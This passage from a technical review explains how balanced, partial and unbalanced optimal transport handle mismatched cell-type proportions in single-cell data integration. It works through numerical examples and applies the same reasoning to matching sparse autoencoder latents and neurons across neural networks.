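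After each integration, a classifier labelled cells according to their nearest neighbours. With every method, it generally did worse on whichever type the team had reduced. Only B cells were unaffected. B cells are unlike any other type in the sample, whereas the two kinds of monocyte resemble each other, and the two kinds of T cell resemble each other and natural killer cells. When the team merged similar types into broader groups and repeated the test, the effect was much weaker. Part of the drop may come from the classifier having only about half as many examples of the reduced type to learn from.

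The number of clusters also changed, even though all six types were still present in at least one batch. Having fewer cells can itself reduce the number of clusters, but that can't be the whole explanation, because scVI's clusters stayed fairly stable while Scanorama lost many. Many marker genes moved by as much as ten places in the ranking for their cell type, so an analyst who names clusters by their top ten markers could name them differently. Markers for natural killer cells shifted even when the team had cut some other type, probably because these cells had mixed with T cells.

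Two properties of a cell type helped predict how well integration would preserve it. *Relative cell-type support* is the logarithm of the number of cells of that type across all batches. *Minimum cell-type center distance* is the distance between the centres of the type and the most similar other type. Neither property is a sufficient predictor alone. In datasets that were already imbalanced, plasmacytoid dendritic cells were poorly preserved because they were very rare, although they are quite distinctive. Natural killer cells were common but poorly preserved because they are so similar to T cells. The types most at risk are therefore those that are both rare and similar to another type.

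This matters for cancer research because tumour cells resemble the healthy cells they came from. In eight biopsies of pancreatic tumours, reducing the number of either cancer cells or normal cells of the same tissue made the reduced group harder to classify. Reducing the number of surrounding cells, which greatly outnumbered both, made little difference.

Common measures of integration quality can miss such failures. In a blog post about the study, Maan gives a simulated example with two classes of 500 points and one of 20. A clustering that merges the small class into a large one scores 0.915 on the adjusted Rand index, a standard measure of agreement with the true classes, but 0.543 on a version that gives each class equal weight. The share of latents matched between two dictionaries can likewise be high even if every latent for one small topic lacks a match.

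Maan writes that none of the tested methods handled imbalance well, including some whose developers had claimed they could. *Coralysis enables sensitive identification of imbalanced cell types and states* (Sousa, Smolander and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer method that does better. Coralysis divides the cells into two clusters, then four, eight and sixteen. In each round it trains a classifier on representative cells from every batch within every cluster, which stops a large batch from dominating.

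Sousa and colleagues tested their own method, Coralysis, against six others on Maan's blood data, with 200 cells per type in each batch. They cut B cells or one of the two kinds of monocyte to 10%, 5% or 0% in one batch. Coralysis ranked first in every case except the complete removal of B cells, where it came fifth. fastMNN came second overall, while Harmony and scVI did poorly, especially with the monocytes.

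They also used one batch as a reference to label cells in the other. With one type in the reference cut to 10%, Coralysis labelled 85% to 96% of the cells correctly. With that type removed, it labelled 80% to 82% correctly. The highest possible score was 83%, because one cell in six belonged to the missing type. Coralysis gave most of those cells the name of the closest remaining type.

Missing cell types cause problems for other methods too. *A comprehensive benchmarking study on computational tools for cross-omics label transfer* tests 27 methods that use gene expression data to label cells in DNA accessibility data. When the team removed cell types found in only one dataset, 18 methods improved on at least one measure. Some of this gain may be automatic, since the team also removed those types from the scoring.

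### Balanced transport

Optimal transport represents each dataset as a total mass of 1, divided among its items. Item *i* in the source has mass *a*ᵢ, item *j* in the target has mass *b*ⱼ, and moving one unit of mass from *i* to *j* costs *c*ᵢⱼ. A plan *P* lists how much mass goes from each source item to each target item, and the best plan has the lowest total cost:

$$\min_{P \ge 0}\;\sum_{i,j} c_{ij}\,P_{ij} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j P_{ij} = a_i,\qquad \sum_i P_{ij} = b_j$$

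The transport is *balanced* because every source item must send all its mass and every target item must receive exactly the mass assigned to it. Gromov-Wasserstein matching usually has the same constraints, but it compares distances within each dataset, whereas here we know the transport cost of each pair directly.

In this invented example, the source is 60% T cells, 30% B cells and 10% monocytes. The target is 20% T cells, 60% monocytes and 20% dendritic cells. The costs measure how different the types are:

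| Source | To T cells (0.2) | To monocytes (0.6) | To dendritic cells (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T cells (0.6) | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B cells (0.3) | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Monocytes (0.1) | 4 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose we first send everything to the target's monocytes and then look for savings. The target's T cells can receive only 0.2. Redirecting a source T cell there saves 4 per unit, and redirecting a B cell saves 3, so T cells should fill that space. The target's dendritic cells can also receive 0.2. Redirecting a B cell there saves 1, redirecting a T cell saves nothing, and redirecting a monocyte adds 1, so B cells should fill it. The best plan is:

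| Source | To T cells | To monocytes | To dendritic cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| T cells | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| B cells | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Monocytes | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

This transport plan has a total cost of 0.4 × 4 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.6, and it matches 70% of the mass to the wrong cell type. Two-thirds of the T cells match monocytes, although matching them to the target's T cells would have zero cost. None of the B cells match T cells, the type they most resemble, because other cells already take up all of the target's T-cell mass.

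Better measurements would not help. A type's correctly matched mass can't exceed its share in either dataset, so the most that any plan could match correctly is

$$\sum_{\text{shared types}} \min(a_t, b_t) = \min(0.6,\,0.2) + \min(0.1,\,0.6) = 0.3$$

whatever the costs are. Missing types are only part of the problem. Of the 0.7 in wrong pairs, 0.4 comes from T cells, which are in both datasets and go wrong only because there are more of them in one.

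A common next step is to move each cell to the average position of its partners. The source's T cells would then end up two-thirds of the way from the target's T cells to its monocytes. Mutual nearest neighbours would do better here. With *k* = 1 on the same cost table, T cells pair with T cells, monocytes with monocytes, and B cells and dendritic cells stay unpaired.

Finding the exact best plan is slow for large datasets, so researchers usually add a penalty that makes the problem easier. The version that Suvorikova and colleagues use is

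$$\min_{P}\;\sum_{i,j} c_{ij}P_{ij} + \varepsilon \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\ln\frac{P_{ij}}{a_i b_j}$$

with the same constraints as before. The second term is smallest when every item spreads its mass over all the targets in proportion to their size. The number ε sets how strongly the penalty pulls the plan in that direction. *Sinkhorn's algorithm* solves this version:

1. Replace each cost by $e^{-c_{ij}/\varepsilon}$, so that cheap pairs get large entries.
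2. Multiply each row by whatever number makes it add up to the source item's mass.
3. Multiply each column by whatever number makes it add up to the target item's mass. This usually spoils the row totals.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the rows and columns are both right.

With ε = 1, the row for T cells starts as 1, 0.018 and 0.018, and the first round multiplies it by about 0.58 to make it add up to 0.6. The table settles after about six rounds:

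| Source | To T cells | To monocytes | To dendritic cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| T cells | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| B cells | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Monocytes | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

This plan has a transport cost of 2.73 and puts 74% of the mass in wrong pairs. A smaller ε brings it closer to the exact plan but takes more rounds. With a very large ε, the costs have almost no effect on the plan, and 82% of the mass is in wrong pairs. Every entry is positive, so a positive entry isn't evidence of a match.

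### What counts as size in a neural network

In single-cell data, each cell counts once, so a cell type's size is its number of cells. When two models' spaces are aligned, a concept's size can likewise be defined as the number of tokens that express it. If both models read the same texts, each concept has the same size in both. If they read different texts, such as medical passages for one and travel passages for the other, a concept's size can differ between them, just as a cell type's size can differ between single-cell datasets.

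Matching features is less straightforward because we can measure a latent's size in at least three ways. We could count every latent once, use its firing frequency (the share of tokens on which it is active), or use its *activation energy* (the average of its squared activation). These measures can give opposite rankings. Suppose a latent for commas is active on 10% of tokens at a strength of 1, and a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge is active on 0.1% of tokens at a strength of 20. The two are equal by count, but the comma latent is 100 times larger by frequency, and the bridge latent is four times larger by energy (0.4 versus 0.1).

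Firing frequency is the closest counterpart of a cell count, but the two transport methods below use the other two definitions. None of the three depends only on the network, since the count depends on the size of the dictionary, and frequency and energy depend on the text.

Nobody appears to have repeated Maan's experiment on networks, for example by cutting one topic to 10% of the text used to train one of two SAEs. By analogy, features that are rare and similar to other features should be the hardest to match. But similarity may not make matching harder, because Lim and colleagues found that latents with close neighbours in their own dictionary recurred most reliably across seeds. Their result is not a direct test, since they varied the seed and not the balance of the data.

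Ghosh and colleagues come closer. They compared two ways of choosing a small set of activations to train an SAE, random sampling and farthest-point sampling. The latter keeps choosing activations that are far from those already chosen, so it overrepresents unusual ones. With 5 million tokens from Gemma 2 2B, the activation vectors it chose were 29% longer on average than those in the full data. The resulting SAEs reconstructed activations less well, but in 79% of comparisons a language model's descriptions of their latents better predicted where the latents would be active. The mix of training data therefore affects an SAE even when the amount is fixed, so a difference in mix between two SAEs would act as a batch effect.

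### Giving every unit the same weight

Khosla and Williams applied balanced transport to neurons. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, describe each neuron by its activations over a shared list of inputs, **x**ᵢ in one network and **y**ⱼ in the other. If the networks have *N*ₓ and *N*ᵧ neurons, each neuron in the first has a mass of 1/*N*ₓ and each in the second 1/*N*ᵧ. The distance between the networks is

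$$d = \sqrt{\min_P \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,\|\mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{y}_j\|^2}$$

They compare the first network's neurons to warehouses with equal stocks, which must supply a second set of warehouses as cheaply as possible. If both networks have the same number of neurons, there is always a best plan that pairs them one to one, which the Hungarian algorithm finds. If the numbers differ, some warehouses must split their stock.

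Soft matching gives a single number for how different two networks are, and forced matches are useful for that purpose. In an example from Khosla and Williams, networks X and Y have three neurons each and nothing in common, while network Z has six neurons, one copy of each neuron in X and Y. Matching each neuron in X or Y with its most similar neuron in Z gives a perfect score, which wrongly suggests that X and Y are alike. Soft matching gives each comparison with Z a score of 0.5, because each neuron in X or Y has a mass of 1/3 but its copy in Z can receive only 1/6, so the other half of its mass has to go to unrelated neurons.

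That half correctly lowers the score for the whole network, because X lacks half of what Z has. But the plan would mislead someone who used it to look up each neuron's counterpart, because it shows every neuron in X as only half matched, even though Z contains an exact copy of each one.

Khosla and Williams tested the score on image classifiers that differed in seed, training data or architecture. They gradually rotated the axes of one network, which changes what each neuron responds to but preserves the distances between inputs. The score fell as the rotation increased, so individual neurons in separately trained networks correspond better than chance. Measures that ignore rotation can't detect this correspondence.

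Equal weights are a natural choice for neurons, whose number is part of the network's design. They are less suitable for latents because the researcher chooses the size of the dictionary. Suppose one dictionary has three latents, for San Francisco, bridges and travel writing, and another splits the San Francisco latent into four. With equal weights, each latent has a mass of 1/3 in the first dictionary and 1/6 in the second. The four San Francisco latents together must receive 4/6, but the single San Francisco latent has only 2/6 to send. The bridge and travel latents must therefore send half their mass to San Francisco latents, although each has a perfect counterpart in the second dictionary.

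Matching two dictionaries of equal size one to one gives every latent a partner, however dissimilar the two are. Ghosh and colleagues used the Hungarian algorithm to match SAEs to a reference SAE trained on their full data, once by encoder and once by decoder. For one type of SAE trained on 5 million tokens, both matchings gave the same partner for 66.6% of latents, even though very few of these pairs were similar enough to count as shared. With 50 million tokens, the matchings agreed for 83.5% of latents.

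Partners with low similarity could have quite different meanings. In one pair, a latent for the word "average" in statistical text matched one for mathematical formatting. In another, a latent for medical words, especially those about cancer, matched one for mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with high similarity, both latents were active on comparatives such as "more than".

The agreement between encoder and decoder may partly be a technical artefact. In two of these three pairs, the latents have the same index in both dictionaries (2782 and 1507). With at least 16,000 latents, that would almost never happen by chance, so the two SAEs probably started from the same random directions. One of these pairs matches a latent for "average" with one for mathematical formatting, seemingly because they began as the same latent and then learned different things. If the other SAEs in the study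 also shared a starting point, the 66.6% overstates how many latents two independent runs would agree on.

### Weighting latents by energy

Suvorikova and colleagues use activation energy as the mass, so latent *j* gets the weight

$$a_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]}{\sum_{l}\mathbb{E}[f_l^2]}$$

The cost of a pair is 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is the pair's co-activation. The cost is 0 if the two latents' activations are always proportional and 2 if they are never active together. Sinkhorn's algorithm then finds the transport plan.

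Energy weights solve the San Francisco problem in the ideal case, where a latent splits cleanly. The children's energies then add up to the parent's, so no mass needs to come from bridges or travel writing. But if the parent splits into four equal children, each has a co-activation of 0.5 with it and therefore a transport cost of 1, half the maximum. A perfect split thus raises the measured difference between two dictionaries even though no information is missing.

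Absorption has a similar solution. Suppose 10% of the energy of the "starts with L" latent comes from the word "lion", and the "lion" latent in the other dictionary has absorbed this part. Without the entropy penalty, the best plan sends 90% of the L latent's mass to its counterpart and 10% to "lion". Suvorikova and colleagues prove these results for small groups of latents in isolation, under simplifying assumptions. In a full dictionary, all the latents compete for the same mass.

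One test of the method used TinyStories-1M, a very small language model trained on children's stories. Five SAEs with 64 latents each were trained on the same data with different seeds, and each pair was compared on passages about animals and on passages about family. The average cost was 1.028 for animals and 1.054 for family. The difference is only 2.6%, but the cost was higher for family in all ten pairs.

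Whether a researcher would notice this difference depends on the weights. With the same cost tables, the difference was 15.0 standard errors from zero with energy weights but only 1.5 with equal weights. One-to-one matching gave a difference of 1.1 standard errors. Suvorikova and colleagues warn that the larger result doesn't mean that energy weights give a more powerful test, because the methods measure different quantities.

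They also attributed about 64% of the difference to the change in weights between the two topics and 36% to changes in which latents were active together. Equal weights are the same for both topics, so using them excludes the effect of weight changes by definition. The 64% could arise because family passages rely more on latents that match poorly, or because the SAEs distribute energy less similarly on those passages. Biologists face the same question when two tissue samples differ, because the cells themselves may have changed, or only their proportions.

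The topic difference did not replicate in larger models. With ten seeds each for GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and TinyStories-33M, the confidence intervals all included zero. Even for the small model, with five seeds, the choice of seeds contributed about twice as much uncertainty as the choice of documents. A comparison based on one pair of SAEs could therefore be misleading, however many documents it used.

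One pair of latents shows how size affects individual matches. Latent 21 in one SAE and latent 13 in another both respond most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". On the family passages, latent 21 sent 98.75% of its mass to latent 13, but this made up only 54.76% of latent 13's mass. Both percentages describe the same amount of mass, so latent 13 has about 1.8 times the mass of latent 21. Even if latent 21 had sent everything to latent 13, it would have supplied only about 55.5% of latent 13's mass.

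The low figure is therefore almost entirely a result of size. Latent 13 might cover something broader, but the figure would also be low if both latents were active on exactly the same words and latent 13's activations were about a third stronger. The transport cost between them would then be zero, and 45% of latent 13's mass would still have to come from other latents. Suvorikova and colleagues say that these fractions don't by themselves establish that two latents mean the same thing. A feature that only one network represents would also get partners, because the transport has to move all its mass.

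Low-energy latents accounted for a surprisingly large part of the differences between SAEs. The team ranked the latents in the three larger models by their energy on neutral text and divided them into groups:

| Group of latents | Share of energy | Share of transport cost |
|---|---|---|
| Highest energy | 50% | 16–29% |
| Lowest energy | 10% | 28–40% |

The lowest group's share of the cost is roughly three to four times what its energy would predict. These shares are approximate, because the team measured energy on neutral text and cost on the two topics. The result is consistent with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that latents that don't recur across seeds contribute little to reconstruction. Some of the cost may also come from forced matching. When two high-energy counterparts have slightly different weights, the surplus weight must be matched to other latents, and it can use up the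 capacity of a small latent's true partner. Rare latents matched best in the pruning experiments, but a shared seed may explain that.

### Features that are active on almost everything

Weighting latents by energy or frequency gives a lot of weight to those that are active nearly everywhere, and such latents can dominate a measure of similarity. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026) show how severe this can be in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*. They match items between symbolic systems, such as a theorem written for two proof checkers, or a term in a Chinese ontology and its English equivalent. Both items go through the same language model and SAE, so the study is relevant to matching networks only by analogy.

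The method describes each item by the average activation of every latent and compares items by cosine similarity. Without reweighting, latents that are active on more than 1% of ordinary tokens contributed 56% to 91% of the similarity, depending on the task. One latent, labelled "mathematical or programming notation", is active on 99% of ordinary tokens and was among the five largest contributors in 99% of the matches.

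Yang and colleagues correct for this with a technique from search engines. They multiply each latent's activation by

$$\text{idf}_j = \max\!\left(0,\;\ln\frac{N}{1+n_j}\right)$$

where *N* is the number of items and *n*ⱼ is the number of items on which latent *j* is active. A latent that is active on every item gets a weight of zero. After this step, the ubiquitous latents supplied at most 6% of the similarity. The right match for the Chinese word for "fee" moved from 40th place to first, and most of the similarity then came from a latent for fees and payments.

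Accuracy also improved, with the mean reciprocal rank (1 if the right match always comes first) rising from 0.49 to 0.90 for theorems in the proof checkers Lean and HOL Light. A random dictionary with the same weighting reached only 0.35, so the learned latents matter as well as the weights. The figures for ubiquitous latents probably exaggerate the contrast, because Yang and colleagues calculated them only for pairs that the reweighted method had matched correctly.

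The same problem could affect transport between two networks. If a few ubiquitous latents account for much of the energy and match well, the total cost will be low even if the latents for specific concepts match badly. Weighting by rarity would reverse this imbalance, but it would put most of the mass on latents whose activity researchers can estimate from only a few examples. Researchers could avoid choosing between the two weightings by reporting match rates separately for common and rare latents, much as Maan's balanced scores weight every cell type equally.

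## Transport that may leave cells or features unmatched

Balanced transport produces wrong pairs because every item has to send or receive its full mass, even if it has no counterpart. Two common methods relax this requirement. *Partial transport* matches only a fixed share of the mass, and *unbalanced transport* lets the plan depart from the original masses but penalizes the difference. The researcher has to choose the share or the strength of the penalty, and this choice can determine which cell types or features seem to be missing.

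### A fixed share or a price

With masses *a*ᵢ and *b*ⱼ and costs *c*ᵢⱼ as before, partial transport solves

$$\min_{P \ge 0}\;\sum_{i,j} c_{ij}P_{ij} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j P_{ij} \le a_i,\quad \sum_i P_{ij} \le b_j,\quad \sum_{i,j}P_{ij} = s$$

The masses are now upper limits, and *s* is the share of the total to match. Setting *s* = 1 gives balanced transport again.

In the earlier example, the source had 60% T cells, 30% B cells and 10% monocytes, and the target had 20% T cells, 60% monocytes and 20% dendritic cells. Balanced transport had a total cost of 2.6 and put 70% of the mass in wrong pairs. With *s* = 0.3, the best plan matches 0.2 of the total mass between T cells and 0.1 between monocytes, with zero cost and no errors. With *s* = 0.5, the plan must match another 0.2. The lowest-cost remaining pair is B cells with dendritic cells, at 3 per unit, so the total cost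 rises to 0.6 and 40% of the matched mass is wrong. Every further pair has a cost of 4 per unit.

Instead of fixing *s*, we could charge a price *t* for each unit of source mass that stays unmatched, together with the unit of target mass it would have filled:

$$\min_{P \ge 0}\;\sum_{i,j} c_{ij}P_{ij} + t\Big(1-\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\Big)$$

with the same upper limits. Another match is now worth making only if it adds less than *t* per unit to the cost. In the example, any price below 3 gives the plan for *s* = 0.3, a price between 3 and 4 gives the plan for *s* = 0.5, and a higher price gives the balanced plan. *Efficient Solvers for Partial Gromov-Wasserstein* (2024) describes its own penalty as akin to the "Lagrangian form" of fixing the matched mass. In ordinary transport, every *s* corresponds to some price because the lowest possible cost is a convex function of *s*. Nothing guarantees this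 for Gromov-Wasserstein matching, which compares distances within each dataset.

Now suppose that the target contains 80% T cells and 20% monocytes, and the costs stay the same. All the source's T cells and monocytes match their own types at no cost, which leaves 0.2 of spare T cells and 0.1 of spare monocytes in the target. The source's B cells have no counterpart, and what happens to them depends on the price:

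| Price *t* | B cells matched to T cells | B cells matched to monocytes | B cells unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

Matching a B cell to a T cell carries a penalty of 1. At *t* = 2, leaving the B cell unmatched carries a larger penalty, so two-thirds of the B cells get a T-cell partner, compared with none at *t* = 0.5.

If the target tissue has no B cells, the lower penalty for unmatched mass is right. But the spare T cells could be B cells that an analyst labelled as T cells because their measured expression had shifted, in which case the higher penalty is right. The masses and transport costs are identical in both cases, so whether the method treats a type as absent or shifted depends on the penalty, not on the data alone.

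The penalty for leaving a cell unmatched must be higher than the cost of matching it to its own type across the batch effect, and lower than the cost of matching it to the nearest wrong type. In this example, the penalty must be between 0 and 1. If a batch effect added 1.5 to every matching cost, the range would be 1.5 to 2.5, and a penalty of 0.5 would leave every cell unmatched. No single penalty works if the batch effect moves some types further than the distance to the nearest other type.

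Most unbalanced methods use a smoother penalty. If *r* is the list of totals that the source items send under the plan, and *k* is the list of totals that the target items receive, the problem is

$$\min_{P \ge 0}\;\sum_{i,j} c_{ij}P_{ij} + \rho\,\mathrm{KL}(r\,|\,a) + \rho\,\mathrm{KL}(k\,|\,b), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(r\,|\,a)=\sum_i \left(r_i\ln\frac{r_i}{a_i}-r_i+a_i\right)$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the totals equal the original masses and grows as they move apart. A large ρ therefore brings the plan close to balanced transport. Suppose a source item of mass *a* and a target item of mass *b* can only match each other, at cost *c*. Setting the derivative to zero gives the matched mass:

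$$p = \sqrt{ab}\;e^{-c/2\rho}$$

If T cells make up 0.6 of the source and 0.2 of the target, and matching them has a transport cost of 0, partial transport can match at most 0.2. The KL version matches √0.12, or about 0.35, whatever the value of ρ. It treats the target as if its sample had contained more T cells, which makes sense when both tissues contain a cell type but one sample captured more of it.

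The matched mass also never reaches zero. For a B-cell mass of 0.3 and a dendritic-cell mass of 0.2, with a transport cost of 3, it is 0.21 at ρ = 10, 0.05 at ρ = 1 and less than 10⁻⁷ at ρ = 0.1. A researcher who wants a list of missing cell types therefore needs to choose a cutoff as well as ρ.

### Pamona and SCOTv2

Biologists often measure gene expression in one sample of cells and chromatin accessibility (which stretches of DNA are open for use) in another sample from the same tissue. The two datasets have no cells or features in common. Pamona and SCOTv2 align them with relaxed versions of Gromov-Wasserstein matching. Both methods link each cell to its nearest neighbours in the same dataset, then define the distance between two cells as the length of the shortest path through these links.

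Pamona uses partial transport, and the user enters the number of cells that the datasets share. Cao's *Pamona.py* gives each cell a mass of 1/*n*, where *n* is the size of the larger dataset, and matches a total mass equal to the shared number divided by *n*. It also adds a virtual cell to each dataset, with just enough mass to absorb everything that should stay unmatched in the other. Matching a real cell to a virtual cell carries no penalty, but matching the two virtual cells carries a penalty 100 times the largest penalty for any pair of real cells. The extended problem is balanced, so Sinkhorn's algorithm can solve it.

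By default, Pamona sets the number of shared cells to the size of the smaller dataset. It then has to match every cell in that dataset, even if the larger one lacks some of its cell types. The user can enter an estimate instead. An example in the software's documentation, *Manifold alignment for heterogeneous single-cell multi-omics data integration using Pamona*, uses an estimate of 138 shared cells, while its evaluation code treats 142 as shared. If the user knows the cell types, Pamona can also lower the transport cost of matching cells of the same type.

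Demetci, Santorella and colleagues (2022), in *SCOTv2*, use the KL penalty instead:

$$\min_{P\ge0}\sum_{i,j,k,l}\left(D^X_{ik}-D^Y_{jl}\right)^2P_{ij}P_{kl} - \varepsilon H(P) + \rho\,\mathrm{KL}(r\,|\,a)+\rho\,\mathrm{KL}(k\,|\,b)$$

Here *H*(*P*) is the entropy of the plan, and including it makes the problem easier to solve. Without labels, SCOTv2 searches for the ε and ρ that minimise the Gromov-Wasserstein distance between the aligned datasets. This favours alignments in which the two datasets have similar shapes, but it can't determine which match is right when two cell types are interchangeable, as "bridge" and "tunnel" were in the earlier example.

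The main tests use two datasets in which biologists measured two properties in the same cells. SNARE-seq covers gene expression and chromatin accessibility in 1,047 cells from four human cell lines. scGEM covers gene expression and DNA methylation, a chemical marking of DNA, in 177 human cells turning into stem cells. Demetci and colleagues either removed one cell type from one side or reduced the number of cells of a different type on each side. They then measured how often a classifier trained on half the aligned cells identified the type of the others. SCOT is the earlier, balanced version of their method.

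| Test | SCOTv2 | SCOT | Pamona |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNARE-seq, all cells | 0.826 | 0.852 | 0.554 |
| SNARE-seq, one type missing | 0.653 | 0.572 | 0.423 |
| SNARE-seq, two types thinned | 0.751 | 0.588 | 0.419 |
| scGEM, all cells | 0.509 | 0.423 | 0.385 |
| scGEM, one type missing | 0.521 | 0.323 | 0.414 |
| scGEM, two types thinned | 0.415 | 0.314 | 0.308 |

SCOTv2 and SCOT ran with automatically selected settings, and Pamona ran with its defaults. SCOTv2 beat SCOT in all four tests with missing or thinned cell types, which is fairly good evidence that relaxing the mass constraints helps. SCOT did slightly better on the complete SNARE-seq data, where no relaxation was needed.

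The comparison with Pamona doesn't show that a KL penalty is better than a fixed share. On the complete SNARE-seq data, Pamona matches every cell by default, as SCOT does, yet it scored 0.30 lower. Something other than the treatment of unmatched mass must explain that gap, and it probably affects the other rows too. Relative to their scores on the complete data, Pamona dropped less than SCOTv2 in three of the four tests, although its lower starting score also left it less room to drop.

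When Demetci and colleagues removed a cell type from the gene expression data and gave every method its best settings, SCOTv2 beat Pamona by 0.786 to 0.62 on SNARE-seq but only by 0.542 to 0.538 on scGEM. The four Pamona settings they list as tuned don't include the number of shared cells. The default for that number is correct when only one dataset has lost cells, but it forces too many matches when each dataset has lost cells of a different type.

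A classifier's accuracy also doesn't reveal how many cells of the missing type received a partner. In one set of results, SCOTv2 moves each cell to the weighted average of its partners:

$$\mathbf{x}_i \;\mapsto\; \frac{\sum_j P_{ij}\,\mathbf{y}_j}{\sum_j P_{ij}}$$

Dividing by the total places a cell among its partners even if it sent only a millionth of its mass. The totals in the plan show that such a cell was almost unmatched, but the aligned positions do not, so anyone looking for missing types should check the totals before using the positions.

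Overall accuracy can obscure how well a method handles a cell type that is nearly missing from one side of the data. In a dataset of mouse mammary cells, proliferating secretory cells make up 758 of the 26,273 cells on the gene expression side but only 7 of the 21,262 on the chromatin side. SCOTv2 had an accuracy of 0.584, compared with 0.466 for SCOT and 0.417 for Pamona. Proliferating cells are under 2% of the combined data, so getting all of them wrong would hardly change these scores.

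*SCOT+* (Baker, Pham and colleagues, 2026) combines SCOTv2 and several related methods in one package. The team took 2,407 blood cells with measurements of both gene expression and chromatin accessibility. They discarded a different random share of each cell type, up to half, from each of the two datasets. Unbalanced Gromov-Wasserstein matching reached an accuracy of 92.5%, and the package also outperformed Pamona on this data. Every cell type was still present in both datasets, so this tested how the method handles unequal sizes but not missing types. The team searched over ρ values of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and they recommend a grid search in general.

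In another test, they aligned brain cells from mice and lizards and matched each mouse cell type to its strongest lizard partner. Accuracy rose from 57% to 71% when they supplied known gene correspondences. They note that mouse astrocytes have no corresponding type in the lizard data. Choosing the strongest partner can't show that a type has no counterpart, because even a type that sends very little mass has a strongest partner.

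### Learning the cost along with the plan

Pardini and Papagiannouli (2025), in *Structured Matching via Cost-Regularized Unbalanced Optimal Transport*, avoid comparing distances within each dataset. They learn a linear map *M* from one space to the other together with the plan:

$$\min_{P\ge0,\;\|M\|\le r}\; -\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,\langle M\mathbf{x}_i,\mathbf{y}_j\rangle + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{source totals}) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{target totals})$$

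The first term rewards pairs that point in similar directions after the map is applied. The algorithm alternates between finding the best plan for the current map and the best map for the current plan. The best map is the sum of the products **y**ⱼ**x**ᵢᵀ, weighted by *P*ᵢⱼ and rescaled to the allowed size *r*.

On scGEM, Pardini and Papagiannouli subsampled one cell type on each side at 30%. Accuracy was 0.477 with balanced transport and 0.665 with the best penalty, λ = 1.3. The other penalties gave 0.604 to 0.664, so relaxing the masses mattered more than the exact penalty. On the complete data, accuracy rose only from 0.661 with balanced transport to 0.689 with the best penalty, and one penalty did no better than balanced transport. They tuned λ using known cell types, which may not be available for a new pair of datasets.

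For networks, *M* would play the same role as the linear maps that researchers fit between activation spaces, and the relaxed masses could allow for topics that only one set of texts covers. By analogy, the method might help align two models that have processed different texts, but Pardini and Papagiannouli tested it only on cells.

Biologists also adjust the masses to follow cells as they develop. Sequencing destroys cells, so biologists sample different ones at each time point and use transport to infer which earlier cells gave rise to which later ones. Suppose an early sample is half stem cells and half mature cells. By the next sample, the stem cells have doubled and the number of mature cells hasn't changed, so stem cells make up two-thirds. Balanced transport would match a third of the early mature cells to later stem cells, as if they had reverted. Waddington-OT, an early method of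 this kind, multiplies each early cell's mass by its expected number of descendants, which it estimates from the activity of genes for cell division and death. The stem cells then start with two-thirds of the mass, and no mature cell has to change type. Because these growth estimates are rough, the method also uses a KL penalty that lets the plan depart from them. A newer toolkit, moscot, applies the same idea to much larger datasets.

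### Partial soft matching between networks

*Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence* (Kapoor, Williams and Khosla, 2026) applies partial transport to neurons. As in soft matching, all the neurons in a network have equal mass. The plan matches a share *s* of the mass, and the transport cost between two neurons is higher when their activations correlate more weakly over a shared set of inputs. A neuron that sends or receives almost no mass counts as unmatched.

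To choose *s*, they use a rule called the *L-curve*:

1. Solve the problem for a series of evenly spaced values of *s* and record each total cost, ζᵢ.
2. For each value, compute how sharply the curve bends there: ζᵢ₊₁ − 2ζᵢ + ζᵢ₋₁.
3. Choose the value with the sharpest bend, or elbow.

In the first cell example, as *s* increases in steps of 0.1, the cost is 0 up to *s* = 0.3, then 0.3, 0.6, 1.0 and so on. The bend is 0.3 at *s* = 0.3 and 0.1 at *s* = 0.5, so the rule gives *s* = 0.3, which is correct.

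In the first of two simulations, Kapoor and colleagues gave one population 120 neurons and the other 190. The first 100 in each carried related signals, and the rest were random noise. Full matching paired noise with noise. The L-curve gave *s* = 90/190, or about 0.47, and the resulting plan left the noise unmatched. Each neuron in the larger population can receive at most 1/190 of the mass, so the true matches could have carried 100/190, or about 0.53. The chosen *s* was therefore slightly too low, and the plan left out about a tenth of the mass that had a real counterpart.

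The second simulation compares two models with a reference population of 100 signal neurons. Model A contains counterparts of all 100 plus 60 noise neurons. Model B has 100 neurons, of which 80 match the reference. Kapoor and colleagues define A as the closer model because it preserves more of the reference's neurons.

| Method | Model A | Model B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full soft matching | 0.339 | 0.415 | B |
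| Partial soft matching | 0.715 | 0.645 | A |

Full matching gives B the higher score because it spreads the mass evenly over all the neurons in a network. Each of A's 160 neurons can receive only 1/160 of the mass, so at most 100/160, or 62.5%, can go to true partners. For B the limit is 80%. The two scores are in nearly the same ratio as these limits.

Whether full matching is wrong depends on what A's 60 extra neurons are. If they are noise, they shouldn't count against A. If they represent real features that the reference lacks, A differs from the reference in a way that B doesn't, and a measure of overall similarity should count that difference. The extra neurons in the simulation were generated as noise, but nobody knows in advance whether a real network's extra neurons are noise.

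The partial scores also seem to be averages over the matched mass alone, because discarding pairs is unlikely to double a total. Such an average tends to rise as the worst pairs are dropped. Two networks that shared only one neuron in a hundred could score close to 1 at *s* = 0.01. We can infer little from a high score about how much two networks have in common unless we also know *s*.

Partial matching also breaks the triangle inequality, as Kapoor and colleagues point out. For example, suppose one network has only feature 1, another has features 1 and 2 in equal amounts, and a third has only feature 2. With *s* = 0.5, the second network is at distance zero from both of the others, although those two share no features. Using these distances to group many networks into families therefore requires further checks.

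### Image classifiers and brains

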